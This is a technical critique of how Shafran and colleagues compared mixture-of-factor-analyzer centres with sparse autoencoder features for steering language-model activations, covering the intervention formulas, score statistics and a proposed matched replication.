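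This loss hardly affects the final score, because a harmonic mean depends mostly on the smaller of its two numbers. For a method with a concept rating of 0.14, lowering the fluency from 1 to 0.85 reduces the final score only from 0.246 to 0.240. Plotting concept ratings against fluency would show the trade-off much better than the combined score does.

The two methods also steered towards different concepts, because the target for each centre or SAE feature was its own description. As with the interpretability fraction, these descriptions came from different sources. The effect of a centre for films is easy to recognize in a 50-token completion, but the effect of an SAE feature that tracks punctuation may not be, even if the feature works exactly as described. DiffMeans used the SAE's descriptions as its targets, so it would have had the same disadvantage.

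### Moving towards a centre, adding a direction

The interventions differ as well. For an MFA centre μ, the new activation is an interpolation,

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ

and for an SAE direction f it is a sum,

x′ = x + αf

The difference arises because a centre is a location, whereas an SAE feature is only a direction. Interpolation with α = 0.5 moves the activation halfway to the centre and halves its original contents, including information about the preceding words, which may explain part of the MFA's loss of fluency. SAE steering adds a direction to the activation without scaling down what was already there.

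Shafran and colleagues tested both interventions on Gemma layer 18 with 100 units per method that they didn't use in the main results. The table gives the mean final scores.

| Unit | Interpolation | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| MFA-32K centre | 0.24 | 0.124 |
| SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.195 |

Centres score higher than SAE features with interpolation and lower with addition. Centres clearly need interpolation, but we can't tell from these scores which intervention is better for SAE features. Their mean score drops by only 0.018 without addition, although the paper says that performance "degraded sharply". Individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.2, so with 100 features each mean is uncertain by about 0.02.

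Addition may have been an unfair test for the centres. Each centre includes the global mean, so adding a centre also adds a large vector unrelated to the concept. Subtracting the mean first would remove this problem.

With each method's preferred intervention, the MFA's mean score is only 23% higher than the SAE's, whereas its median in the main results is double the SAE's. The samples differ, but both results could be right. The standard deviation of the SAE scores is larger than their mean, which suggests that a few features steer well and many hardly steer at all. A typical centre would then steer much better than a typical SAE feature, but the best SAE features could steer as well as the best centres. Someone who wants to steer towards one concept would choose a feature that works, so the median of a random sample may not be the most relevant number.

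The two methods' strengths also differed in how finely they covered the useful range. In one of Shafran and colleagues' training tests, the average distance between two centres was about 108. If an activation is that far from its target, the listed interpolation strengths, from 0.15 to 0.8, move it by between 16 and 87. Adding a unit-length SAE direction with strength α moves it by α, and only three of the 14 listed strengths (20, 40 and 60) fall within that range. The search for the best strength would then have been much coarser for the SAE, even counting both positive and negative strengths. On a layer with smaller activations, more of the SAE's strengths would be in the useful range.

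Taking the best of many strengths also raises every score, because some sets of eight completions match a concept by luck. Neither the centres nor the SAE features have a baseline for this. A suitable baseline would be the best-rated set from the same number of completions, generated without intervention and rated against the same descriptions.

### A matched comparison

All the MFA scores above come from the group that first applied MFAs to language models, so an independent replication would be useful. It could also compare the methods under more closely matched conditions.

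- **Training data.** Both methods should learn from the same activations. Shafran and colleagues have released MFAs trained on general text at four layers, so a first step would be to run RAVEL and MCQA on these and compare them with the public SAEs at the same layers. A second comparison could train both methods on the task's prompts.
- **Candidate units.** The mask should choose from similar numbers of vectors. Where that isn't possible, the SAE could first discard all directions that are never active on the task's prompts.
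- **Mask parameters.** Both methods need the same training schedule, the same number of settings to try and a final score on prompts that played no part in choosing them. The results should also state how many dimensions the mask swaps. A mask that swaps almost everything hasn't localized much.
- **Size of the change.** Steering scores should be compared at equal values of ‖x′ − x‖, the distance the activation moves, with equally many strengths for each method.
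- **Target concepts.** Both methods should steer towards the same list of concepts, with the best unit for each concept chosen on separate prompts.

Makelov and colleagues' two tests would add a check on what each method leaves out. The first is the substitution test, scored on a specific task. The second replaces an activation with the average activation plus the residual, x − x̂. If the network can still do the task, the reconstruction wasn't necessary, and the method has missed information that the network uses. This check matters for MFAs because they usually have the larger residual.

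A fairer steering intervention for mixtures might move an activation from its current centre to the target and leave its position within the region unchanged:

x′ = x + α(μ_target − μ_current)

Like the SAE's intervention, this one adds a vector without shrinking the rest of the activation. The global mean cancels out because it is part of both centres. But the local offset keeps the directions of the old region, which may not be meaningful in the new one, so this intervention would work best between neighbouring components whose subspaces overlap.
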